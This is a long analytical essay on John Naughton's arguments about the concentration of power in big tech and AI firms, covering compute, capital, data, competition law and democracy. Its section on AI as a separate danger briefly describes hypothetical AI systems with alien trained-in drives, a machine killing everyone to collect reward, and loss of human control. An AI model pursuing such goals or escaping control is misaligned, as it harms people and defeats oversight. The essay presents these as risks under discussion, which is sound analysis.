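# John Naughton on the concentration of power in big tech and AI companies

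## Who John Naughton is, and why Naughton compares corporations to superintelligent machines

John Naughton, born in 1946, is an Irish academic and journalist who writes the technology column of the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, and a blog called Memex 1.1. He is a systems engineer by background, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor John Naughton*, and he studies how digital technology affects society. Much of his journalism is about the companies that own that technology.

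According to his own page on Memex 1.1, Naughton is a senior research fellow at the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, a Cambridge University institute. He and Steven Connor founded the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy there in 2020, and he chairs its advisory board. He also directs a fellowship programme for journalists at Wolfson College, Cambridge, and is emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University. From 2013 to 2018 he ran a research project on conspiracy theories and democracy with the historian Richard Evans and the political theorist David Runciman. Naughton is a critic of the technology industry, but the same page also lists him as an investor in technology start-ups.

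Naughton was the *Observer*'s television critic in the mid-1990s. His technology column was still running in the autumn of 2026, when he reprinted a column on why women take up AI more warily than men in his blog post *Monday 19 October, 2026* (Naughton, 2026). The blog goes out by email three days a week, and a typical edition has a photograph, a quotation, some music and a recommended essay with a few lines of comment. Much of the evidence for what Naughton thinks therefore consists of short remarks on other people's writing, and a recommendation is weaker evidence than a column in which he makes his own argument.

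### The argument in four premises

Naughton has made his case in pieces over the years. Put together, it has four premises: a few firms control what AI development needs, that control gives them power well beyond the markets they sell in, democracies check this power badly, and competition law can reduce it.

The first premise is mostly about foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Training and running them takes compute (chips and data centres), data, skilled people and a lot of money. Economists call the steps from these inputs to the product a customer uses a value chain, and the claim is that the same few firms control the important steps. Naughton calls these firms Gamman, an acronym for Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. They are incumbents, firms that already dominated a market when the new technology arrived. Open-weight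 models complicate the claim because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so the developer cannot easily limit access to them.

Naughton pointed to an example of corporate power beyond markets in Memex 1.1's *Forget Zuckerberg and Cook's hypocrisy* (2021): the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which lets corporations spend freely on political communication. He has mostly been impatient with the weakness of democratic checks. When the *Economist* ran a leading article and a briefing in January 2018 on how to bring the technology giants under control, Naughton asked only what had taken them so long (*The 'techlash' goes mainstream*, 2018).

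Antitrust is the American name for law against monopolisation and against mergers that harm competition; Britain and the European Union call it competition law. The most relevant enforcers here are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two US federal antitrust agencies, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Merger control is a regulator's power to review, block or undo acquisitions. When a court or regulator finds against a company, it can impose a structural remedy, which changes what the company owns, for instance by forcing it to sell a business, or a conduct remedy, which changes how the company behaves.

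A reader could accept the first three premises and still think competition law is the wrong tool. Naughton's underlying idea that corporations are a kind of superintelligent machine gives some reason to think so.

### Superintelligent machines since 1600

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, wrote about an "ultra-intelligent" machine that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Good thought it would be the last invention people had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was in favour of building it. Williams (2026) points out in *Musing On AI From 1964* that Good's paper starts from the thesis that human survival depends on having such a machine early.

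Naughton opened a 2018 *Observer* column with Good's proviso about control. The newspaper's headline was "Rule by robots is easy to imagine – we're already victims of superintelligent firms"; Naughton's own headline, on Memex 1.1, was the milder *We already know what it’s like to live under Artificial Intelligences*. He drew two questions from Good. The first was how long it would take to build superintelligent machines, and his answer was "longer than you think". The second was what it would be like to live with them, or under them. Naughton replied that people already know, because corporations are superintelligent machines and people have lived with them since about 1600, the year Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company.

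Naughton spelled out the comparison in 2021, after the computer scientist Stuart Russell had given the BBC's Reith Lectures on AI. He argued that a large corporation has more brainpower than any person and often more than a government, is immensely rich, and can outlive everyone who works for it. Its overriding objective is to maximise value for shareholders, whatever the damage to anyone else. Naughton's example was Facebook. In an internal memo of June 2016, Andrew Bosworth, one of its senior executives, wrote that because the company connects people, "all the work we do in growth is justified", including questionable ways of importing users' contacts. The memo is vivid but slightly shaky evidence, because when it leaked in 2018 Bosworth said that he had written it to provoke an argument and had never agreed with it.

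Naughton made the argument more carefully in his February 2021 column, without relying on anyone's memo. He wrote that Facebook would still be toxic if it employed only clones of St Francis of Assisi, because its purpose would be the same. It follows that the character of Mark Zuckerberg or Apple's Tim Cook hardly matters, and that reformers should work on the corporate machine's "purpose and obligations".

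None of this was new, as Naughton found when a colleague's email sent him back to his diaries. He had picked up the idea in 2017–18 at seminars that Runciman ran in Cambridge. Runciman argued there that Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, the seventeenth-century philosopher's picture of the state as an artificial person, was essentially an AI. The philosopher Philip Pettit added that corporations are intrinsically sociopathic. The legal scholar Joel Bakan's book *The Corporation* (2003) was part of the background to these arguments, and Naughton concluded that the idea had been around for quite a while. Others had reached it by thinking about AI. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* replies to a scenario in which a machine kills everyone to collect more of its reward. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who calls corporations "slow AIs", made the case to hackers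 in Leipzig in December 2017, in a keynote titled *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). According to Boing Boing's summary (2017), Stross also said that the billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they only nominally command.

Naughton stated the idea most sharply on 26 November 2025, in an entry archived with Memex 1.1's *Monday 1 December, 2025* (2025) that recommended Andrew Brown's essay on the Vatican as the world's oldest computer. He wrote that much of the nervous speculation about a world dominated by superintelligent machines is "fatuous", because we already know that such a world is like living in a contemporary liberal democracy. He cited Stross, the political scientist Henry Farrell, who classes large language models (the systems behind chatbots) with markets, bureaucracies and states as devices for processing information, and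 Runciman, whose book *The Handover* (2023) groups corporations, states and AIs in its subtitle. He added that these are all metaphors, with the usual upsides and downsides, and are useful as tools for thinking.

That concession weakens his argument. A metaphor can suggest where to look, but it cannot settle what life under superintelligent machines would be like, and "fatuous" is justified only if that is settled. Farrell's claim may not be a metaphor at all. Naughton listed "cultural technology" first among ten metaphors for AI in April 2026, but *Is ‘cultural technology’ a metaphor for AI?* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public, reports that a visitor who saw the column immediately objected that this was no metaphor. If Farrell means it literally, as a classification, members of the same class can still differ greatly, as rowing boats and aircraft carriers do even though both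 are vessels.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison is strongest on goals. Nobody at a large company chose profit as its purpose, and a chief executive who gave it up would probably not last. An AI system's behaviour likewise depends on what its training rewarded, regardless of what its developers hoped for. Quiet Babylon extends the argument by supposing that pursuing profit was for a long time close to improving people's lives, though not the same thing. On this account, weak firms had to make better products to profit, but once they were strong enough, they could reshape the world to suit themselves. Researchers who worry about AI describe the same pattern, in which a goal that stands in for the real one works well until the system pursuing it becomes powerful. The blogger admits to putting the argument together in haste and doesn't address how much of the harm firms do fits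 the pattern. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* likewise calls corporations sociopaths, but also a great force for good.

Corporations resemble superintelligent machines less closely in what they can do. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to beginners, says corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, and borrows three categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks better than any person can. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds. Corporations come closest to the third, though Bostrom keeps the term for systems far more powerful than any existing organisation. They also fall short of Good's definition. A firm can hire a brilliant mathematician, but adding a thousand colleagues does not produce theorems that no human being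 could prove. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post that defends the idea of intelligent organisations, records this objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who thought organisations less versatile than people. The post answers that organisations have preferences and a great deal of power to act on them. That is true, and it is enough for Naughton's worry about power, but it does not make them superintelligent in Good's sense.

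Another difference is that firms are made up of people, who can leak documents, go on strike, resign or testify. A firm can make decisions only as fast as its meetings allow. A legislature can rewrite its obligations, and a court can fine it, split it or wind it up. Naughton's fourth premise relies on this difference between firms and superintelligent machines, which nobody proposes to control through lawsuits.

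The comparison also fits that premise awkwardly. On the 2021 account, the machine's purpose is what needs to change. Competition law acts on a company's size and conduct but leaves its purpose alone, so splitting one profit-maximiser produces two. Changing the purpose would be a matter for company law. Naughton could answer that smaller machines do less damage and that rivals restrain one another. This is reasonable, but it is an ordinary argument about concentrated power and doesn't depend on comparing companies to AIs.

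### The case that AI is a separate danger

People who accept the comparison have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Some think society should restrain corporations as it would a dangerous machine, while others think that if we have managed to live with corporations, we will manage to live with AI. Naughton favors the first conclusion, but he comes close to the second when he calls the speculation fatuous.

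The best reply to Naughton starts from his own remedy, which is to change the machine's purpose. In the lectures he admired, Russell took up the description of corporations as profit-maximising algorithms and said that it was silly to blame them, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules" (summarised in World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*). People can rewrite those rules, but it is much less clear that anyone has written the rules for AI. Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, discussed this with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. On this view, developers grow AI systems rather than craft them as engineers craft ordinary machines. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until the outputs score well, and any resulting drives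 may be alien to the people who set the scores. The usual parallel is evolution, which selected human beings for reproduction, yet they invented contraception. If that is right, nobody yet knows how to reliably change the purpose of a very capable AI. It would also lack the brakes that work on companies, such as staff who can refuse an order and slow meetings.

How worrying this is depends on whether AI systems stay inside institutions that people run. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* considers the case where they do not, because people have automated the corporations themselves. A company without employees would keep the single-minded goal that Naughton complains about but lose the people who now slow it down. His comparison would then be nearly literal, and he would be wrong to reassure us that we already know what living with superintelligent machines is like.

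Naughton could fairly reply that companies decide which AI systems to build and how fast, under the same pressure for profit that he describes, so anyone who fears losing control of AI has a reason to care who controls the companies. Russell worries about both corporate power and losing control of AI, without contradiction. But this reply doesn't show that the fear of losing control of AI is unfounded.

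### "Longer than you think"

Naughton dismissed worries about superintelligent machines partly because, as he remarked in *Managing the future that’s already here* (Memex 1.1, February 2018), the machines had been 20 to 50 years away ever since people first worried about them. He quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Naughton thought that "about right". He suggested that talk of a remote future drew attention away from the AI that a handful of corporations were already using.

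"Longer than you think" gives no date, so strictly nothing can refute it. The remark about Mars has aged badly. By late 2026 AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They do not yet surpass people at everything, as they would have to under Good's definition, but the horizon is no longer receding in the way Naughton described. Respected experts shared his view in 2018 and later that it was far off. The Herald reported that Russell told an audience in 2021 that general-purpose AI was still a long way off. Russell then told a story about Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed the idea of power from atoms in September 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell saw the distance as a reason to start preparing,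 while Naughton had seen it as a reason to talk about something else.

Naughton's tone has since shifted, but not consistently in one direction. In *What links AI and JMW Turner?*, published in June 2026, Naughton (2026) compared AI to the locomotive in Turner's *Rain, Steam, and Speed*, with humanity as the hare on the track. Turner's hare could at least see the engine, but Naughton wrote that AI is worse because its opacity is "baked into its architecture" and we cannot make out what is coming. This is far more worried than the remark about overpopulation on Mars, and hard to reconcile with the claim, seven months earlier, that we already know the answer. In *Friday 6 November, 2026*, Naughton (2026) praised Erik Larson's analysis of a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the best overview he had seen. Larson advises treating an AI system's surprising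 behaviour as an engineering matter and asking first what objective its makers specified, what permissions it had and what it was designed to optimise, which are much the same questions that Naughton asks about corporations. Soares would say that, for the most capable systems, the last question may have no answer that an engineer can look up.

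## How a few companies came to control what AI needs

Who controls AI companies matters more if only a few companies can build advanced AI. Naughton's first premise is that only a few can, because the same firms control the compute, capital, data and talent. He has written far more about compute and capital than about data and talent. The argument about data and talent relies mostly on other people's work, above all the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024).

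### Compute

In September 2023, Naughton asked how Nvidia, best known for its graphics chips for computer games, had come to be worth a trillion dollars. The company had just reported quarterly revenue of $13.5 billion, at least $2 billion more than Wall Street had predicted, he wrote in the Observer's *How savvy trillion-dollar chipmaker Nvidia is powering the AI goldrush* (2023). Graphics chips do many simple calculations at the same time, which is also what training an AI model requires. Naughton saw Nvidia as the merchant who sells picks and shovels in a gold rush and makes money whether or not the prospectors find gold.

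In November 2026 the news agency Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, more than eight times the figure that amazed Wall Street in 2023. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, a margin that competition would usually reduce.

Some of Nvidia's most prominent competitors are also the biggest buyers of its chips. The research group Epoch AI tracks who owns AI chips and measures their capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google has the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost four million of that comes from TPUs, which Google designs itself. Amazon also has its own chip, Trainium. These alternatives weaken Nvidia's hold over AI but not Gamman's, since Google and Amazon are both members.

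Nvidia, Google and Amazon all design chips and rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the advanced ones. In *Tacit knowledge, chips and geopolitics* (2023), published in the Observer a month after the Nvidia column, Naughton blamed this dependence on a worship of "optimisation and efficiency". He argued that nobody cared where the factories were as long as consumers could get the products, until the pandemic exposed how fragile the supply chains had become. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, so a competitor cannot simply buy it. A commentary from King's College London explains Taiwan's lead in much the same way. A rival needs decades of accumulated knowledge, a dense network of suppliers and an exceptional engineering workforce, as well as capital and equipment. Elon Musk has announced a chip venture in Texas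 that may cost around $25 billion, but the knowledge, suppliers and workforce may be harder to obtain than the money.

TSMC is the narrowest point in the value chain, but it is not part of Gamman, the group of firms that Naughton worries about. A competition authority in London or Washington can do little about this bottleneck, because breaking up Google would not create another chipmaker like TSMC.

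### Capital, and what a minority stake buys

Naughton made the argument about capital in an April 2024 *Observer* column, "The big tech firms want an AI monopoly". Microsoft had reportedly put $13 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon had put $4 billion into its rival Anthropic. AI start-ups had raised $27 billion in 2023, but only $9 billion of it came from venture capital firms, the usual backers of young technology companies. Most of the other $18 billion probably came from large technology companies, though the figure alone doesn't prove it.

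Naughton inferred that the incumbents were repeating a tactic that had worked before. Google bought YouTube in 2006, and Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, while each was still too small to be a serious threat. In November 2025, after a lawsuit over the two Facebook purchases had failed, Naughton still described them on Memex 1.1 as "preemptive strikes against potential competitors".

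But Google and Facebook bought those companies outright, so they could set the strategy, combine the data and overrule the founders. A minority shareholder has no right to do any of these things. Naughton's inference therefore holds only if a minority stake, together with any agreements that come with it, gives an incumbent enough influence to stop a start-up from becoming a rival.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public offers a partial test of whether Amazon controls the company as Meta controls Instagram. According to *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026), the plan gives seven co-founders 50.1% of ordinary shareholders' voting power through a single share. If they vote together, Amazon cannot outvote them, however much it has invested.

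Anthropic's supply contracts bind it more tightly. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investment newsletter's tally of contracts for AI computing power, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable. They include deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic must pay a minimum whether or not it uses the computers, although it can leave if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The co-founders can outvote Amazon as a shareholder, but Anthropic must still pay Amazon as a supplier. This dependence differs somewhat from the kind Naughton described, because the contracts guarantee suppliers an income without letting them decide what Anthropic builds.

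The investments in the 2024 column also look small beside what the labs now spend. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. Amazon's $4 billion would cover about five weeks of that spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue has also grown, from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A leading lab probably needs an incumbent's investment less than it did in 2024, but a newcomer needs it more because entering the market now costs so much more.

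### Data and talent

Naughton has written little about AI developers' need for data that others control. He came closest in a November 2025 column, which he introduced on Memex 1.1 under the title "Would you pay an AI to read your book?" The writer Kevin Kelly had predicted that authors will soon pay AI companies to train on their books, because a work that AI systems haven't been trained on will be "essentially unknown". This reminded Naughton of a 2014 European Court of Justice ruling that gave people a right to have embarrassing pages removed from search results. He took the ruling as an implicit admission that someone who can't be found on Google doesn't exist. Both examples concern the power a company has once its product is dominant. They don't explain why so few companies can train a model, and neither does his concern about firms that collect data on people's intentions.

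Radsch (2024), in *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it's Too Late*, argued that foundation models need unprecedented amounts of data, which gives incumbents a "potentially insurmountable advantage". The CMA described a possible feedback loop, in which privileged access to a good model strengthens a firm's hold on a service such as search, the service generates more data, and the firm uses the data to build a better model.

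The same paper gives some reasons to doubt that the advantage is insurmountable. Developers without a large platform were licensing text from publishers and online forums and training on synthetic data generated by other models. OpenAI and Anthropic built their leading models without starting from a search engine or a social network. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described it as spending heavily to catch up. Data surely helps, but starting with a lot of it has been neither necessary nor sufficient for building a leading model.

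Naughton comes closest to discussing talent in his column on tacit knowledge, which is about making chips rather than training models. The evidence here again comes mainly from the CMA, which cited reports that OpenAI had offered Google's researchers up to $10 million a year and that Google had responded with stock worth millions. Microsoft had hired the chief executive and other staff of a start-up called Inflection AI. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, presented its findings in *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase* and said regulators should be vigilant about hiring arrangements whose outcome resembles a full acquisition.

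Rich companies have an advantage in hiring AI researchers, but the incumbents do not always win. In the CMA's example, OpenAI was trying to lure people away from Google. Meta later offered top researchers enormous pay, and Mark Zuckerberg personally delivered soup to some of them, but these efforts had not put Meta in the lead by the following spring.

### Cardell's three risks

Controlling an input does not by itself harm anyone, but Cardell described three ways an incumbent might use its position to hold back competition. Naughton drew on her warning in his April 2024 column.

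One is to restrict access to key inputs. A cloud company with its own AI model could refuse compute to the developer of a rival model, or offer it on poor terms. It might also do this to protect an older business, since a start-up could use a capable model to build a better search engine or word processor. Cardell stressed that AI threatens some of the markets in which incumbents are strongest, so they have both the motive and the means to shape it.

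Incumbents could also exploit their existing hold on consumers and businesses. By 2024 Microsoft had built its Copilot assistant, which runs partly on OpenAI's models, into Office and Windows. Someone who writes in Word all day may never look for another assistant, even if a better one exists. The CMA accepted that building AI into familiar products can benefit users, but it worried that bundling and pre-installation would leave rivals with no practical way to reach customers.

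The remaining risk is that partnerships reinforce incumbents' power. The CMA found an "interconnected web" of over 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the Gamman firms. Cardell granted that partnerships can help competition and that independent developers may even need them to succeed. But a firm that controls compute or a route to customers can demand a lot from a start-up that needs both. She also suspected that companies might have structured some of the deals to stay outside merger control.

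These were warnings about what firms could do, and the CMA did not claim to have found any firm doing it. The count of 90 is also a crude measure because it doesn't show how much influence each deal carries, and partnerships range from multibillion-dollar investments to distribution agreements. The Gamman firms also do not form a single bloc. The CMA's chart of the value chain, which leaves out Nvidia, places Google at eight of nine steps, from compute to mobile phones, but Apple and Meta at only three each. Google and Microsoft compete in search, cloud computing and AI models, and Cardell wanted to protect this kind of competition between incumbents as well as competition from start-ups.

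### The case that the market is competitive

Some observers in 2024 saw a much healthier market. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that AI was competitive. The Centre for European Reform said that AI had already made Nvidia a new technology giant and that many start-ups could become powerful too, although it thought the large technology firms might remain important. The CMA itself reported that developers had released more than 120 foundation models in about six months and were competing intensely.

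The optimists have been largely right about the models themselves. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's latest model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company belongs to Gamman, so if the incumbents invested in them to keep serious rivals from emerging, it hasn't worked.

Open-weight models limit what any AI lab can charge, because customers can download models that match the quality of the best closed ones from a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives complained that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models that are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Despite the wide use of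 Chinese models, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Who owns the computers

Critics of the industry reply that very few companies own the computers that all these models run on. Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker wrote in a December 2023 article, which The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* quotes, that "there is no AI without Big Tech". They argued that almost every start-up depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing infrastructure and for access to consumers.

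The ownership figures support them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned only about 5%. The two labs with the best models own hardly any of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives these estimates for December 2025:

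| Lab | Compute in use (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Where the lab gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly parent company |
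| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres |

Open-weight models don't remove this dependence, because running a large one for many users still takes a data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer open models through their clouds.

It is less clear how much power this gives the owners, because they also depend on two large buyers. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of that total. Oracle and Microsoft have about $300 billion each and Amazon has $248 billion. All of Oracle's share comes from OpenAI, so Oracle would be in serious trouble if OpenAI could not pay.

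The labs' suppliers have also not behaved as Cardell feared. Google competes directly with Anthropic but keeps selling it more compute. SpaceX, another competitor, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic an entire data centre in Memphis. Any supplier that refused would lose the sale to a competitor. Compute became scarce in 2026, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30%, but Epoch AI thinks growing demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. This is good evidence that the biggest labs can get what they need, but it doesn't show whether smaller developers can, because they have to pay the higher prices without the same bargaining power.

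If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing, they may end up with most of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025 the five labs in the table probably used less than half of it. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share reaches about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), which summarises a conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, predicts something similar because the two labs earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. A few companies would still control what AI needs, as Naughton says, but two of the most important would be former start-ups.

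### The crash that Naughton expected

These forecasts depend on continued funding, which Naughton doubted. "I'm anticipating a crash in 2026," he wrote on Memex 1.1 on 17 November 2025, adding that he was not an economist and did not invest in shares.

With less than a month of 2026 left, the crash has not come. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has doubled in a year, and worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Campbell Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop the growth of compute in the near term. Naughton appears to have got the year wrong, but he may still be right about the bubble. The spending takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, and so much of the contracted demand comes from two labs that trouble at either one would spread quickly.

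Naughton cites Bill Janeway, an economist and former venture capitalist, who argues that some bubbles are productive. Speculators paid for railways, electricity grids and fibre-optic cables years before anyone knew how to make money from them. The companies that built this infrastructure went bust, but the infrastructure survived, and the new economy grew up around it "largely with new players at the helm". Janeway does not claim to know how closely AI will follow this pattern.

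A crash of that kind could do what Naughton wants from competition law and loosen the incumbents' hold on AI, but there are two reasons to doubt it. AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas railway track lasts for decades, so the new owners would inherit less of value. And Google, Microsoft and Amazon have other profitable businesses, which would probably carry them through a crash that ruined a lab or a heavily indebted cloud company. They could then buy the failed company's data centres cheaply. After the American railway bankruptcies of the 1890s, many of the failed lines got new owners, but the banker J. P. Morgan reorganised a large number of them into a few big systems.

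## What concentrated corporate power does to democracy

Control of chips, data centres and capital earns a few companies high profits. Naughton's second premise is that it also gives them power over democratic politics. In columns and posts from 2025 and 2026, he describes three ways this can happen: owners spend their fortunes on political influence, governments come to depend on infrastructure that private companies run, and AI companies learn to shape what people want. Market concentration matters much more to some of these than to others.

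### Musk's quarter of a billion dollars

In a 2025 *Observer* column, *It might be a small consolation, but Elon Musk is getting poorer*, Naughton cited the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's calculation that most campaign funding for members of Congress came from about 150,000 people, one-twentieth of the richest 1% of Americans. Roughly the same number of Americans are named Lester, so Lessig called his book *The USA Is Lesterland*. Naughton argued that Americans now lived in "Muskland", because the technology industry had since produced fortunes so large that one man, with "a spare quarter of a billion dollars", could pay his way into the heart of government.

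For this to happen, a company has to make its owner very rich, the law has to let the owner spend freely on elections, and a winning candidate has to reward the donor with access or a job. None of these steps requires market concentration. Musk's wealth came mostly from Tesla and SpaceX, neither of which belongs to Gamman. SpaceX dominates rocket launches, but Tesla competes with dozens of other carmakers. Naughton wrote that extreme wealth has always played a role in democracies. The harm therefore comes mainly from private wealth and weak campaign finance law, and more competition would do little about it. Even after a break-up, the shareholders still own the pieces. John D. Rockefeller grew richer after the US Supreme Court split up Standard Oil in 1911.

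It is also unclear how much Musk's money bought. Kamala Harris's campaign raised more than Donald Trump's but lost. Musk got a prominent role cutting government spending, but he and Trump fell out within months. He had bought access, which a president can withdraw. The consolation in Naughton's title did not last either, since Musk ended 2025 richer than ever.

### Starlink and Palantir

In a blog post of 6 March 2026, Naughton (2026) recommended *Sovereignty for sale* (2026), an essay by the British policy writer Sam Freedman on governments' dependence on technology companies. Freedman called the power of these companies over nation states "something new". Naughton added only his agreement ("It is") and an example closer to home, Palantir, the data analytics firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, which the British government had invited into the NHS. In a footnote, Freedman limits his claim to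 the modern era, because the East India Company caused governments plenty of problems. Naughton did not make this qualification, although he traces life under superintelligent corporations back to that company.

Governments come to depend on private services gradually. A government adopts a service because it is good and immediately available, then its staff and systems adapt to it until leaving would be slow and expensive. The supplier can then raise the price, forbid some uses or threaten to withdraw the service.

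Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the clearest case. Musk sent Ukraine thousands of terminals in the first days of the 2022 invasion. In the New Yorker article *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule*, a Ukrainian signals soldier called Starlink "the essential backbone of communication on the battlefield". SpaceX then warned the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for the terminals indefinitely. According to Freedman, Musk began limiting Ukraine's use of Starlink for attacks on Russian territory after he spoke to Vladimir Putin that autumn. Musk later blocked Russian forces from using the network, which hampered their drones and artillery. Supporters of Ukraine may welcome the later decision, but both times a private owner determined what an army could do.

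This harm does come from concentration. SpaceX controls two thirds of the satellites in low Earth orbit and conducts most of the world's orbital launches. A second network of similar quality would give Ukraine an alternative, but the former British security minister Tom Tugendhat, in *Talking to the stars*, describes Starlink's competitors as "catching up but still behind".

Palantir's position in Britain owes more to weak purchasing. The Ministry of Defence gave the company a £75 million contract in 2022 and a £240 million contract in 2025, both without a competition. It justified the second on the grounds that only Palantir could license and fully support the system. Freedman notes that this contract covers a similar service to the first for the same number of years. In the NHS, Palantir worked for free during the pandemic and later won a £330 million contract for a platform that links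 hospital databases. The platform has been useful, for instance in finding patients who were on a waiting list twice, but about half of hospital trusts still do not use it.

Palantir approached the Swiss authorities repeatedly over seven years and made their health officials the same pandemic offer that Britain accepted, but they turned it down. The company was the same in both countries, so this rough comparison suggests that the outcome depended on the buyer. British officials can refuse too. The Mayor of London blocked a £50 million deal between Palantir and Scotland Yard in June 2026, according to the University of Bath's *A new Prime Minister, the same information ecosystem*. Competitive tenders would help, as would contracts that let another supplier take over the system, but only if officials insist on them before they depend on Palantir.

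Freedman reports that 60% of British public sector IT systems run in the cloud, and about 80% of those rely on Microsoft and Amazon. American law can require these companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and a president could use export controls or emergency powers to make them cut off foreign customers. Switching to another American provider might lower the price, but it would leave Britain just as exposed to the US government. France has a domestic alternative in OVHcloud, the largest cloud provider to its public sector. Britain's nearest equivalent, UKCloud, went bust in 2022. Freedman therefore favours spending more of the public technology budget with British-owned firms, which is industrial policy rather than competition law.

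### The intention economy

Naughton's column of 20 February 2026, *Big tech profited from our attention*, is about influence over people's wishes. Google and Facebook made fortunes by capturing attention and selling it to advertisers. Naughton wondered what might replace that business once people took their questions to chatbots. The answer he found most interesting came from a December 2024 paper by two Cambridge researchers, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn. They describe an "intention economy", a market in data that shows what people are likely to want or do before they act.

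People talk to chatbots in an unguarded way, partly because the chatbots flatter them. The AI model would infer their moods, politics and plans from what they say and how they say it. Advertisers would then bid to have the assistant make a suggestion at the right moment. In the paper's example, a user mentions feeling overworked, and the assistant reminds them about a film and offers to book a ticket. The same technique would threaten free elections if it were used to promote a political candidate.

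The paper shows that technology companies are interested in people's intentions. The University of Cambridge's summary lists some of the evidence: OpenAI asked in 2023 for data "that expresses human intention", Meta released a dataset on human intent in 2021, and Apple offered developers tools in 2024 for predicting what a user might do next. Some of this evidence is weak, because OpenAI wanted text, such as long pieces of writing, to train its models, and an "intent" in Apple's software is an action that an app can perform.

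The intention economy is a prediction. Chaudhary and Penn surveyed what executives and researchers had written, and such a survey cannot show whether an assistant can change what someone wants, or by how much. They called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality", a caveat that Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) quotes and Naughton's column omits. According to the same blog post, the idea is probably not fundamentally new, since Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described how business and politics manipulate desires in 1957. Naughton supports his argument with a 2015 study by David Stillwell and colleagues, which found that digital footprints revealed people's personalities more accurately than their friends and family could judge them, but describing people accurately is much easier than changing their minds.

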